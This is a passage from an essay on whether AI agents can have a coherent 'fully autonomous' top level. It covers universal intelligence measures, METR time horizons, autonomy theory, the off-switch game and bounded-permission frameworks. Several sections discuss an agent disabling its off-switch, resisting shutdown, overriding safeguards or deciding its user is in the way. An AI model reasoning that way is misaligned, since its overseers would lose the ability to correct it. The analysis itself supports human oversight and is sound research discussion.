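- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the task.
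- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- Σ adds up over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

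The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because intelligent people favour simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. On an intelligence test, 58 is wrong because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

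The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little anywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats them scores higher, because it gets some reward in a great many environments.

Υ would be awkward to use as a top level, though. No program can calculate K(μ) in general, so evaluators could only estimate an agent's score from a sample of environments. The highest score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer can run. Real programs could in principle come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes, so a level would need a pass mark below the maximum, and the formula provides no basis for choosing one. Human performance doesn't provide a pass mark either. Legg and Hutter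 don't know how a person would score, and they wonder whether people might do no better than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

Because of the weights, the score also reflects much less than "every task." *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A task as intricate as running a hospital would hardly affect the score.

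### Changing the computer changes the winner

The most damaging problem is the choice of reference machine. Programs have different lengths on different machines, so K(μ) depends on which machine Legg and Hutter use. They point out that switching machines changes K(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a 20-bit difference changes it by a factor of about a million.

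*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In one of its examples, the agent's first action decides everything. Going left leads to "heaven", where the agent gets the full reward forever, and going right leads to "hell", where it gets nothing. If the reference machine makes this environment so easy to describe that it has 99.9 percent of the weight, any agent that starts by going left scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001. A program that can only print "left" would beat a brilliant agent that happened to try right first. The ranking reverses if heaven and hell swap places.

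Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its intelligence score as close to the maximum as anyone likes. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen pattern of behaviour, but gives it no further reward once it departs from that pattern. AIXI, which scores highest under one machine's weights, can score close to the minimum under another's.

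One defence is that nobody would choose such a machine. In 2007 Legg and Hutter conceded that the choice could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter also call the machines in their own proofs unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. They describe how Markus Müller tried to find a stable ranking of machines by how easily they simulate each other, and failed because no such ranking exists. Requiring that the machine translate easily into some agreed machine doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the agreed machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on this choice.

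Legg and Hutter can fairly say that no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to Υ, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some algorithms do have an advantage when simpler problems get more weight. But someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can determine which agent scores highest.

Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem in a milder form. In an invented example, agent A scores 90 on coding and 40 on scheduling, and agent B scores 60 and 80. A wins 80 to 64 if coding counts for 80 percent of the total, but B wins 76 to 50 if scheduling does.

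SAE requires a Level 5 car to cope with both motorways and farm tracks, so nobody has to average its performance across them or decide how much each counts. An agent scale could likewise require success at every task if it had a definite set of tasks and a standard for each.

### LeCun against Hassabis

Most people who believe in general intelligence don't mean success at every conceivable task. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a given scope of tasks. By his definition, a claim about intelligence is incomplete without that scope, much as a claim about a Level 4 car is incomplete without its operational design domain.

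Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly over the same distinction in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that brains are the most complex things we know of in the universe and that "they are in fact extremely general".

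If "general" means able to do every possible task, the two unread emails are enough to prove LeCun right. Hassabis avoids that objection by not claiming universality, and the human brain is a good example of something very general but not universal. But "extremely general" is a comparison, and a level needs a threshold. Without one, someone could accept Hassabis's whole argument and still not know whether a particular agent had reached the top level.

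LeCun has since backed a replacement for AGI called superhuman adaptable intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* reports that Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue for the replacement, consider Hassabis's definition either impossible to measure or internally inconsistent. They also object that a definition limited to what humans can do isn't general. They are right about the word "general", but a definition can be useful even if its name is inaccurate. Formal Level 5 doesn't cover every condition either, although the public chart suggests it does.

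### Which human?

SAE's typically skilled driver is a useful standard for driving because most drivers can manage most roads. A typical adult is a less useful standard for work, because one person can do only a small share of the tasks that some adult can do. An agent could match the typical adult at everything and still be unable to draft a will, since most adults can't.

The alternative is to compare the agent with a different person for each task. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in June 2026, uses this kind of comparison. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the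 median expert predicted 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

This defines the scope much better than "any task" does. Statistical agencies already publish lists of occupations, and people in each occupation can serve as the standard. The definition also leaves out most manual work, much as SAE leaves out off-road driving.

The institute's definition is much more demanding than SAE's, however. SAE's standard is an ordinary driver, and the equivalent for other work would be an ordinary accountant at accounting and an ordinary translator at translation. The institute instead requires an agent to outperform nine in ten of them. No human comes near this standard, because nobody is in the top tenth of every profession. An agent could be a better colleague than any living person and still fall short of AGI because it was mediocre at a single profession, such as auctioneering.

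Some forecasters allow exceptions to "every task". The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has defined AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". A commenter on its blog objected that nobody had made "virtually" precise. The share of tasks an AI can do depends on whether we count kinds of task or the time people spend on them. Suppose an agent can do 990 of 1,000 kinds of task, but the other ten take up 30 percent of working hours. It can do 99 percent of tasks measured by kind and 70 percent measured by time.

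When FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared several people's predictions, it defined AGI as existing when machines could do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. "Most" is easier to satisfy than "every", and each task can be weighted by the amount of labour it involves. But because the definition includes cost, an agent could in principle drop below the threshold if electricity prices doubled, without losing any ability. A scale that aims to describe what agents can do should leave out prices.

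| Yardstick | Human standard | Tasks | How many of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Level 5 | Typically skilled driver | Driving on public roads in a region | All that such a driver could manage |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | Mainly non-physical occupations | Every occupation |
| AI Futures Project | Top human experts | Cognitive tasks | "Virtually all" |
| FutureSearch | Human workers, on quality, speed and cost | Purely cognitive labour | Most |

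A whole organisation would be an even stricter standard. No individual can design an airliner, so an agent compared with one person at a time could reach the top level without being able to design one. Anyone hoping to have an agent run a whole company would presumably want it to do what companies do. But organisations can do some things because they have money, property or legal powers, not because they have skill. A tax office, for example, can collect taxes because the law allows it to. An evaluator would have to give the agent the same resources and powers, or exclude failures caused by lacking them, as SAE excludes limits imposed by law.

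For most purposes, an ordinary professional in each occupation seems the best standard of comparison. It is the closest match to the driver in SAE's definition, and employers already know what to expect of one. Tests based on this standard would still miss rare situations, as tests of cars do, but people would at least agree on what the tests were meant to measure.

### What no human can do

Human performance can't serve as a standard for tasks that nobody can do. Finding a proof that mathematicians have sought without success for a century might be an excellent use of an agent, but there is no 90th-percentile professional to compare it with.

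SAE does not require a Level 5 car to handle glare ice, and a car that could would still be Level 5. By the same rule, an agent could reach the top level without exceeding human ability, and exceeding it would not raise the agent's level. The rule also excuses the agent from impossible tasks, such as labelling the same two emails in opposite ways, which removes the contradiction in "all tasks".

The drawback is that the top level is no longer a maximum, because two agents could both reach it even if one could do much more than the other. That would be a serious fault in a measure of intelligence, but it matters less in a scale people use to decide whether they can hand over a given job. Morris and colleagues deal with it by giving superintelligence its own category.

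Another difficulty is that human ability changes with people's tools. A professional in 2026 may use AI agents for part of the work. If agents are compared with the best a professional can do with all available tools, an agent has to outperform a person using that same agent, and each improvement in the agent may raise the standard. Some old software would already outperform a professional with no computer. SAE specifies the equipment, since its driver is at the wheel of a conventional vehicle. An agent scale would need to do the same, for instance by comparing agents with professionals who have the ordinary software of a stated year but no AI agents.

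With those fixes, scope can have a coherent top level. It would be defined by a published list of occupations, with an ordinary professional in each as the standard, and a fixed set of tools. That is much narrower than "any task", and an agent could lose the level whenever somebody revised the list.

### A scale with no top

Researchers can also measure how much an agent can do without defining a top level. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 percent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

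The researchers find the horizon by first timing people with relevant expertise on each task. They then run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 percent of ten-minute tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of ten-hour tasks. Its horizon is two hours. Someone who needed more reliability could use the 80 percent horizon instead, which for this agent would be about 25 minutes.

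In the 2025 paper, frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50 percent horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The definition sets no upper limit, so a horizon could be a month or a decade. Researchers can therefore track progress as a rising number without having to decide whether an agent has reached a top level.

A single time horizon for "any task" would still depend on which tasks were included and in what proportions. The original figures come mostly from software and research tasks. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models have poor vision. At that ratio, an agent with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three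 minutes in visual computer use. The same note gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The time a task takes humans isn't always a good guide to its difficulty either. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of priced software jobs, and found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. METR would have expected one, since better-paid jobs should take engineers longer, and the note's author doesn't know why there wasn't one. Tasks that no human can do have no human completion time, so they can't be placed on the scale.

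By 2026 the measure had also reached a practical limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, but only to 31. When an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence about how long a task would have to be for its success rate to fall to half.

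The times humans take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting errors in these times could lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

METR can raise the ceiling by adding longer tasks, but someone has to do them first. Timing one expert once on each of 31 eight-hour tasks takes about 250 hours. If each task took a working month, the expert would need more than two and a half years, and the models would have changed by then.

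## Can an agent be fully independent of the people it works for?

A published list of occupations could define which jobs a top-level agent must be able to do, but not how much help it may have or who decides what the jobs are for. Level 5 driving allows remote advice and lets people choose the destination, but on some agent scales, an agent is expected to finish its work without consulting anyone.

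### Able to work alone, or allowed to?

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) says that people use the word "autonomy" for two different things. Self-sufficiency is an agent's ability to take care of itself without help, as when someone can live without a carer. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, which lets an agent act without permission, as an autonomous region of a country can.

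NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could do more by themselves than NASA let them do, because a mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, letting a machine operate freely in a situation it can't handle, as with the invoice sorter that files a third of its invoices under the wrong supplier with nobody checking.

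Feng's scale defines Level 5 by self-directedness, while the assisted evaluation measures self-sufficiency. An agent can easily have one without the other.

Bradshaw and colleagues think full autonomy is "barely possible" because no machine or person is competent at every task in every situation. Even a Navy SEAL, whom most people would call highly autonomous, depends on the rest of the team. But this argument mainly shows that no agent can work alone at everything. An agent might still be able to work alone at one job, as their own example of a thermostat suggests. A thermostat can control a room's temperature by itself, though not if it is moved to Antarctica.

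They also doubt that independence is always good. They write that few things trouble a busy team more than a colleague who does excellent work alone but can't coordinate it with anyone else's. An agent that never needed help could still be a nuisance if nobody could find out what it was doing or when it would finish.

### Independent of whom?

Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, treats autonomy as a relation. An agent is autonomous from someone or something in a particular matter, so it can be autonomous from one party and not from another. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguishes between autonomy from the environment and autonomy from other agents. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) adds that autonomy depends on the goal and on the resource the goal requires. A program that books travel may find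 flights without its user's help but depend on her for her passport number.

On this view, we have to specify whom an agent is autonomous from before we can say whether it is "fully autonomous." An agent that depended on nobody would have to supply its own electricity and repair its own computers, and most developers aren't trying to build anything like that. It is more useful to ask whether an agent can be independent of its principal.

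Castelfranchi and Falcone note that belonging to an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but may also increase it, by giving the agent powers and resources. For example, an agent with a company payment card depends on the company but can buy a train ticket without asking anyone.

Another kind of autonomy concerns who sets an agent's goals and plans. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, distinguish three degrees. An agent with executive autonomy carries out a plan that someone else has fully specified. An agent with planning autonomy receives a goal and chooses its own plan. An agent with goal autonomy can have or find its own goals. Feng's Level 5 agent has planning autonomy.

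Luck and d'Inverno, in *Autonomy*, describe a strong view on which an agent is autonomous only if it generates its own goals from motivations, which are more general than goals. Greed, for instance, might lead to the goal of robbing a bank. On this view, an autonomous agent by definition can't be controlled from outside, although its designers can choose motivations that constrain its behaviour. On a weaker view, which they consider more practical, autonomy is roughly independence and comes in degrees.

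An agent with its own goals could still work for someone. Employees have their own goals and adopt their employer's because they want the wages. An AI agent might work on similar terms, though the people it works for would have to keep giving it a reason to do the job. But no agent can be completely free to refuse requests and still guarantee that it will carry them all out.

### What only the principal has

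The main argument against full independence is that, as Falcone and Castelfranchi write, "delegation cannot be complete", because the two parties each hold some of the goals, knowledge and competence that the task requires.

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a hall for a conference. She delegates partly because she doesn't know which halls are free, so she describes the result she wants and leaves the method to the agent. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this open delegation, and they think handing work to an autonomous agent always involves some of it. But if she doesn't know what the agent will find, she can't leave instructions for all of it. The cheapest hall may have steps at the entrance, and she has never said how much extra she would pay to avoid them.

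An agent may need credentials from its principal as well as preferences like this. If a tool requires a key that only the user has, the Level 5 agent that Feng and colleagues describe can't ask for the key, so it keeps trying to solve the problem or changes its approach to avoid it. The user still gets a report, but it may lack the best data.

Authority is different because information can't replace it. Even if an agent correctly predicts that its principal would sign a contract for the hall, the prediction doesn't entitle the agent to sign for her. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that only people decide how much authority to delegate to machines, and only people are held responsible for the consequences.

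An agent that wants to go beyond its instructions has another reason to ask. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several kinds of such help. Suppose the principal asks for a particular hall. The agent could book it and also order lunch, which they call overhelp. It could book a better hall nearby, which is critical help. It could also book nothing, because the date clashes with a wedding the principal has forgotten. They call this hyper-critical help, because the agent serves an interest she didn't consider, without doing what she asked or fully achieving the result. Any of these might please or anger her. They might also disrupt a larger plan the agent doesn't know about, for example if a colleague has already printed the address on the invitations.

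An agent doesn't always need to consult its principal while it works. The principal can supply a lot in advance, such as a password, a spending limit and a list of preferences. For a narrow job like sorting invoices, that may be all the agent ever needs.

It does rule out a guarantee, though. Two principals could send the same request and have the same history, even though one would prefer the cheapest hall and the other would pay more for a step-free entrance. If neither has ever mentioned this, an agent that doesn't consult them has to treat them alike, so it will disappoint one of them. The reasoning is the same as for the two unread emails. A more capable agent could detect any sign of the difference in the record, but no agent can infer a preference when there is no evidence of it.

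### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows precisely, for a simple case, how much an agent gains by asking a principal who may know something it doesn't. The paper examines whether a machine would let people turn it off. The usual worry is that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off.

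The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It wants U to be high, but it doesn't know exactly what U is. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, in a way that bypasses the human, so the human gets U.
- It can tell the human what it proposes and wait. She then either allows the action, and gets U, or switches the robot off, and gets 0.
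- It can switch itself off, so the human gets 0.

Suppose the agent has found a hall and the booking is non-refundable. It estimates an 80 percent chance that the hall suits its principal, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 20 percent chance that it doesn't, which would be worth −20. The three options have these average values:

acting at once = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

asking first = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

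switching off = 0

Asking is worth more because the principal blocks the bad booking and allows the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the advantage of asking over the next best option as Δ. If the human always chooses what is best for her:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

Here P is a probability and E is an average over the cases described after the vertical bar. The first term is how much better asking is than switching off, which is 8 in the example. The second is how much better asking is than acting at once, which is 0.2 × 20 = 4. Δ is the advantage of asking over the better alternative, so it equals the smaller term, 4.

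Neither term can be negative, so in this game an agent never loses by asking a principal who always chooses well. But the game has no penalty for asking, while a real question interrupts someone and takes time. If that lowers the payoff by less than 4, the agent should still ask, and if it lowers it by more, the agent should book without asking.

The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that the hall is suitable:

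| Chance that the hall suits her | Acting at once | Asking first | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 95 percent | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 99 percent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

An agent that has worked for someone for years might be right to stop asking about routine bookings. It would have gained that independence by learning what that person likes.

But these are the agent's own estimates, which might be wrong. If an agent is 99 percent sure that a hall is suitable when the chance is really only 80 percent, it will estimate the advantage of asking at 0.2 instead of 4, and it won't ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent that is overconfident about what people want will be hard to correct. They also found that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, especially when it has many options to choose between, so making every agent very unsure isn't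 a solution.

They add that an agent might know exactly what its principal wants and still lack some fact about the world that the principal knows. For instance, she may have heard that the hall is closing for repairs.

### When the principal is wrong

The advantage of asking depends on getting a good answer. Suppose the principal makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the hall is good or bad. Asking is then worth:

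8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 8 − 12e

Asking is worth 4, the same as acting at once, when her error rate e is one third. If she is wrong more often than that, the agent serves her better by not asking. If she decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth only 2. A switch triggered at random, such as by lightning, gives the same result, so an agent has no reason to keep a switch that carries no information.

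Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a kinder pattern, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

probability that she allows the action = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / β))

The number β measures how error-prone she is. At zero she is always right, and as β grows her choices become more random. With β at 10, she rejects the good hall about 27 percent of the time and accepts the bad one about 12 percent of the time, and asking her is still worth about 5.4. With β at 20, those error rates rise to 38 and 27 percent, and asking is worth 3.9, slightly less than acting at once.

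Their example of a principal who shouldn't have a veto is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a driverless car. The car's job is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off-switch. They stress that the argument depends on the toddler's poor reasoning and wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

Principals who approve everything are a more common problem at work. Feng and colleagues worry that users who only approve an agent's actions will lose interest and start to rubber-stamp them. In the example, if the principal always says yes, the value of asking falls back to 4, minus the loss from the interruption. The agent would appear to be supervised but would do slightly worse than one that never asked.

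The main result doesn't depend on a particular pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The original analysis used a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and the formula above for human error, assumptions that the later paper calls typically unrealistic.

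Other assumptions matter more for real agents. One is that the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what she wants from them, and then decide for itself. They also consider only a single decision, whereas a real agent makes many, and its principal may tire of answering questions.

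The game's biggest assumption is that the robot is trying to do what is good for the human. An agent whose only aim was to make as many bookings as possible would treat a veto as a lost booking. The game shows why a well-meaning but uncertain agent would accept correction, though it doesn't show how to build such an agent.

### When asking is slow, harmful or impossible

Sometimes an agent doesn't have time to ask. Bradshaw and colleagues describe how NASA designed its Remote Agent software to run distant spacecraft without people in the loop, because signals to and from Earth took too long for people to respond to urgent problems or unexpected scientific opportunities. Delay can also matter in the conference hall example. If waiting for the principal's answer meant losing the hall to another customer half the time, asking would be worth only 4, no better than booking at once.

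Asking the user can also make the work worse, which Feng and colleagues give as a possible reason to build Level 5 agents at all. If the information is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce mistakes that the agent would have avoided. In this case, e exceeds one third. The argument is respectable, but it needs evidence from somewhere other than the agent, since an overconfident agent would also conclude that its user was getting in the way. Feng and colleagues partly accept this need for evidence, because they describe cases where it may be possible to demonstrate that people make the result worse.

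People also delegate whole projects to each other. Someone who pays a builder to extend a house doesn't approve each step, but expects a call if the drains turn out to be in the wrong place. The executor of a will is a clearer example, because the person they act for has died and can't be consulted. Executors manage because the will contains instructions, the law gives them authority, and they can ask a court or the heirs about anything unclear. They may still misjudge what the dead person would have wanted, and that person can't correct them.

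An agent that never consults its principal is therefore possible, and may sometimes be the best choice. Full independence is contradictory only when combined with a promise to serve someone. An agent that takes nothing from its principal can't act for her, because it doesn't have her goal. And if it consults nobody, it can't guarantee every principal the right result when some of them differ in ways it can't detect.

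Other versions of full independence are extreme but not contradictory. An agent could work for a year without supervision, set its own goals, or resist every attempt to switch it off. Critics of these versions have to argue that building such an agent would be a bad idea.

### The case against building one

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed recent agent products, industry surveys, news reports and research, and sorted the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they asked what happens as a user hands more control to the agent. They concluded that risks to people increase with an agent's autonomy.

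A language model sometimes produces false information however people use it. If the model chooses which tool to run, a mistake can lead it to choose the wrong one. If it also decides what to do next, one error can cause several more. Mitchell and colleagues fear that at the highest level of autonomy, nothing limits how far the outcome can drift from what anyone wanted. Flexibility also creates risk, since an agent given access to a bank account for shopping can also empty the account.

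Those risks rise gradually, so they don't explain why the line should fall just below the top level. Security is a better reason to draw it there. At the lower four levels of Mitchell's scale, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can create security holes that its developers didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that such an agent might design a process that overrides a safeguard, which would remove the protection meant to catch all the other mistakes.

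The paper's most vivid example is from 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. In terms of the off-switch game, a few minutes' delay did far less harm than acting on the error would have. The example is strong evidence for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but much weaker evidence for keeping them in charge of agents whose worst mistake would be booking an unsuitable conference hall.

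The study is also qualitative, and Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure how fast risk rises with autonomy. They concede that some benefits rise too, such as efficiency and help for people who need it, but they find "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents. The main question is therefore what people gain by giving up their remaining control when a semi-autonomous agent already does most of the work.

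Mitchell and colleagues discuss a few answers from supporters of full autonomy. Some think that building complete agents would help us understand human intelligence, or that strong AI could offset human error and irrationality. Others expect AGI to be fully autonomous, so anyone who wants its help with climate change or hunger would have to accept its autonomy too. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds AGI, people should always keep some control over it.

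That reply answers the argument from AGI, because a system's range of abilities doesn't determine who is allowed to stop it. It is less convincing against the point about human error, because human control does harm if people overrule a machine mainly when it is right. But somebody has to decide when this is happening. If the machine decides, it will sometimes be wrong about its own reliability, and nobody will be able to correct it.

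Direct rebuttals of the paper seem scarce. Feng and colleagues cite it, and their exception for agents in sealed environments comes close to a partial reply. The exception needn't conflict with Mitchell's position, because the seal is itself a constraint. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position as Mitchell.

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that the rush towards full autonomy may be premature, and that deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings carries significant risks "at this stage of development". Someone who holds this view could accept full autonomy if agents became reliable enough, which would be harder for Mitchell and colleagues because they think people should keep some control however good the agents become.

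### Does an off-switch make an agent less than fully autonomous?

Feng and colleagues include an off-switch in their Level 5, so they don't think having one rules out full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues' position is less clear. They describe semi-autonomous systems as those that retain some level of human control, which an off-switch seems to provide, but an agent with an off-switch could also meet their definition of full autonomy.

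Asking whether the agent could disable the switch mostly resolves the conflict. People would keep some control over an agent that couldn't, whatever code it wrote. If the agent could disable the switch, it would work only as long as the agent left it alone. The off-switch game shows that whether the agent would leave it alone depends on what the agent is trying to do and how sure it is of what people want.

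Even a switch that always works gives the principal less than a veto does. In the game, the agent announces what it plans to do and waits. A Level 5 agent on Feng's scale doesn't wait, so the user has to notice a bad action and stop it in time. Suppose the principal manages this for half of the bad bookings and never interrupts a good one:

value with an off-switch = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.5 × (−20) = 6

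The switch adds 2 to the value of acting blind, while a veto adds 4. If nobody reads the activity log, the switch adds nothing. Feng and colleagues list monitoring tools among the unsolved problems for Level 5 because users need to know when to press the switch.

In Castelfranchi's terms, an agent with a working off-switch is autonomous from its user in how it does the job, but not in whether it continues. That seems enough to call it autonomous, just as a region can be autonomous even though the national parliament could take back its powers. Calling it fully autonomous is harder to defend, unless the scale explicitly makes an exception for the off-switch.

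Removing the switch would matter only when somebody tried to use it, and would help only if that person was wrong. That can happen, as the toddler in the driverless car shows. But the person with the switch doesn't have to be the passenger. The car could ignore the toddler and still stop when a parent told it to.

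## If full autonomy is not the target, what should bound an agent?

An off-switch helps only if someone notices a problem. A Level 4 car also has an operational design domain, which limits what it attempts. Taxi companies can sell rides within that domain without waiting for a car that drives everywhere. The obvious equivalent would be an agent that did one kind of work by itself and left the rest to people.

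### Are agents heading for Level 4?

Much recent advice to companies recommends something similar. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI Knows Its Limits* predicts that "bounded autonomy", in which agents have narrow mandates and explicit rules, will scale better than open-ended permission. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes "delegation contracts" for agents that work inside a company's everyday processes. Casanovas and Noriega (2025), in *Governance of artificial agency and AI value chains*, quote a definition from defence research in which autonomy comes from delegating a decision to an authorised entity "within specific boundaries". By that definition, boundaries are part of autonomy, so removing them all wouldn't produce full autonomy.

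In April 2026, the company Andon Labs gave an agent in San Francisco a three-year shop lease, $100,000 in a bank account and one instruction, to make a profit. The agent opened a store, bought stock and hired staff, according to the consultancy Thoughtworks. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan because of an error on a form, and failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day. Thoughtworks reports that no document set out the agent's authority or who was liable for its mistakes. This was an experiment, but INFORMS (2026), an association for operations research, warns that ordinary companies are adopting agents specifically to remove the "human bottleneck", and are losing the checks that used to catch mistakes.

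Level 4 combines a limited domain with no human supervision inside it. Most of the advice on bounding agents adopts only the limited domain. An agent that does a narrow job while a person watches each step is closer to Level 2, so people can agree that agents need boundaries without agreeing on an equivalent of Level 4.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Separating Capability from Permission*, a July 2026 paper from a team at ExxonMobil, distinguishes these questions most clearly. It gives every agent one rating for what the agent is technically able to do and another for what the company lets it do.

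| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What the agent may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when somebody calls it | Run a single task on request |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Advise, while people do the work |
| 3 | Plan and complete tasks that people define | Act under supervision, with approval or safeguards such as a way to undo mistakes |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Work alone towards a set goal, within fixed constraints |
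| 5 | Run a whole operation over long periods | Make decisions alone, within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first rate an agent's capability, which limits the permission it can have, so a C4 agent can have A4 at most. They then consider how much harm the agent could do, whether anyone could reverse that harm and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower permission. An agent that is too risky even at A1 has to go back for redesign.

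The company has deployed two agents with one level less autonomy than they are capable of. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out the cause and starts a job to fill them. It is capable of C4 but operates at A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data later in the process. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on some 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only advise, partly because choosing a part of the wrong size can't be undone once the part is down a well. The company could later raise or lower either agent's autonomy without reassessing its capability.

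These examples show how to use the framework, but not that using it leads to the right levels, since nobody ran the same agents with other permissions for comparison. The ExxonMobil team expects most applications to stay between A1 and A3, so A4, the nearest equivalent of a Level 4 car, would be the exception. Even at A5, which the team nicknames "mind off", people set boundaries before the agent starts.

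The rule that limits C1 systems to A1, where an agent runs only when a person calls it, seems too strict. A thermostat would presumably count as C1, but it can heat a house all winter without anyone's attention. According to the paper, a less capable system may warrant more freedom within a tight scope, but the table doesn't allow for this.

Lowering an agent to A3 also helps only if the supervisor can oversee it effectively. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies written with the consultancy Capgemini, warns that supervisors get tired, may not understand what they are approving, and tend to defer to the machine. It suggests rotating the people who approve actions and regularly testing them on cases with known answers. If a company does neither, its A3 agent may in practice operate at A4.

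Another option is to leave the agent unsupervised but restrict what it can change. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats an agent's capacity to act and the amount of human oversight as separate axes. It finds high autonomy viable even under strict compliance rules if the agent can't alter any system of record, such as a company's official accounts. For example, an agent that reads invoices overnight and lists suspicious ones may waste a reviewer's time with false alarms, but it can't make payments.

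### Writing down a domain

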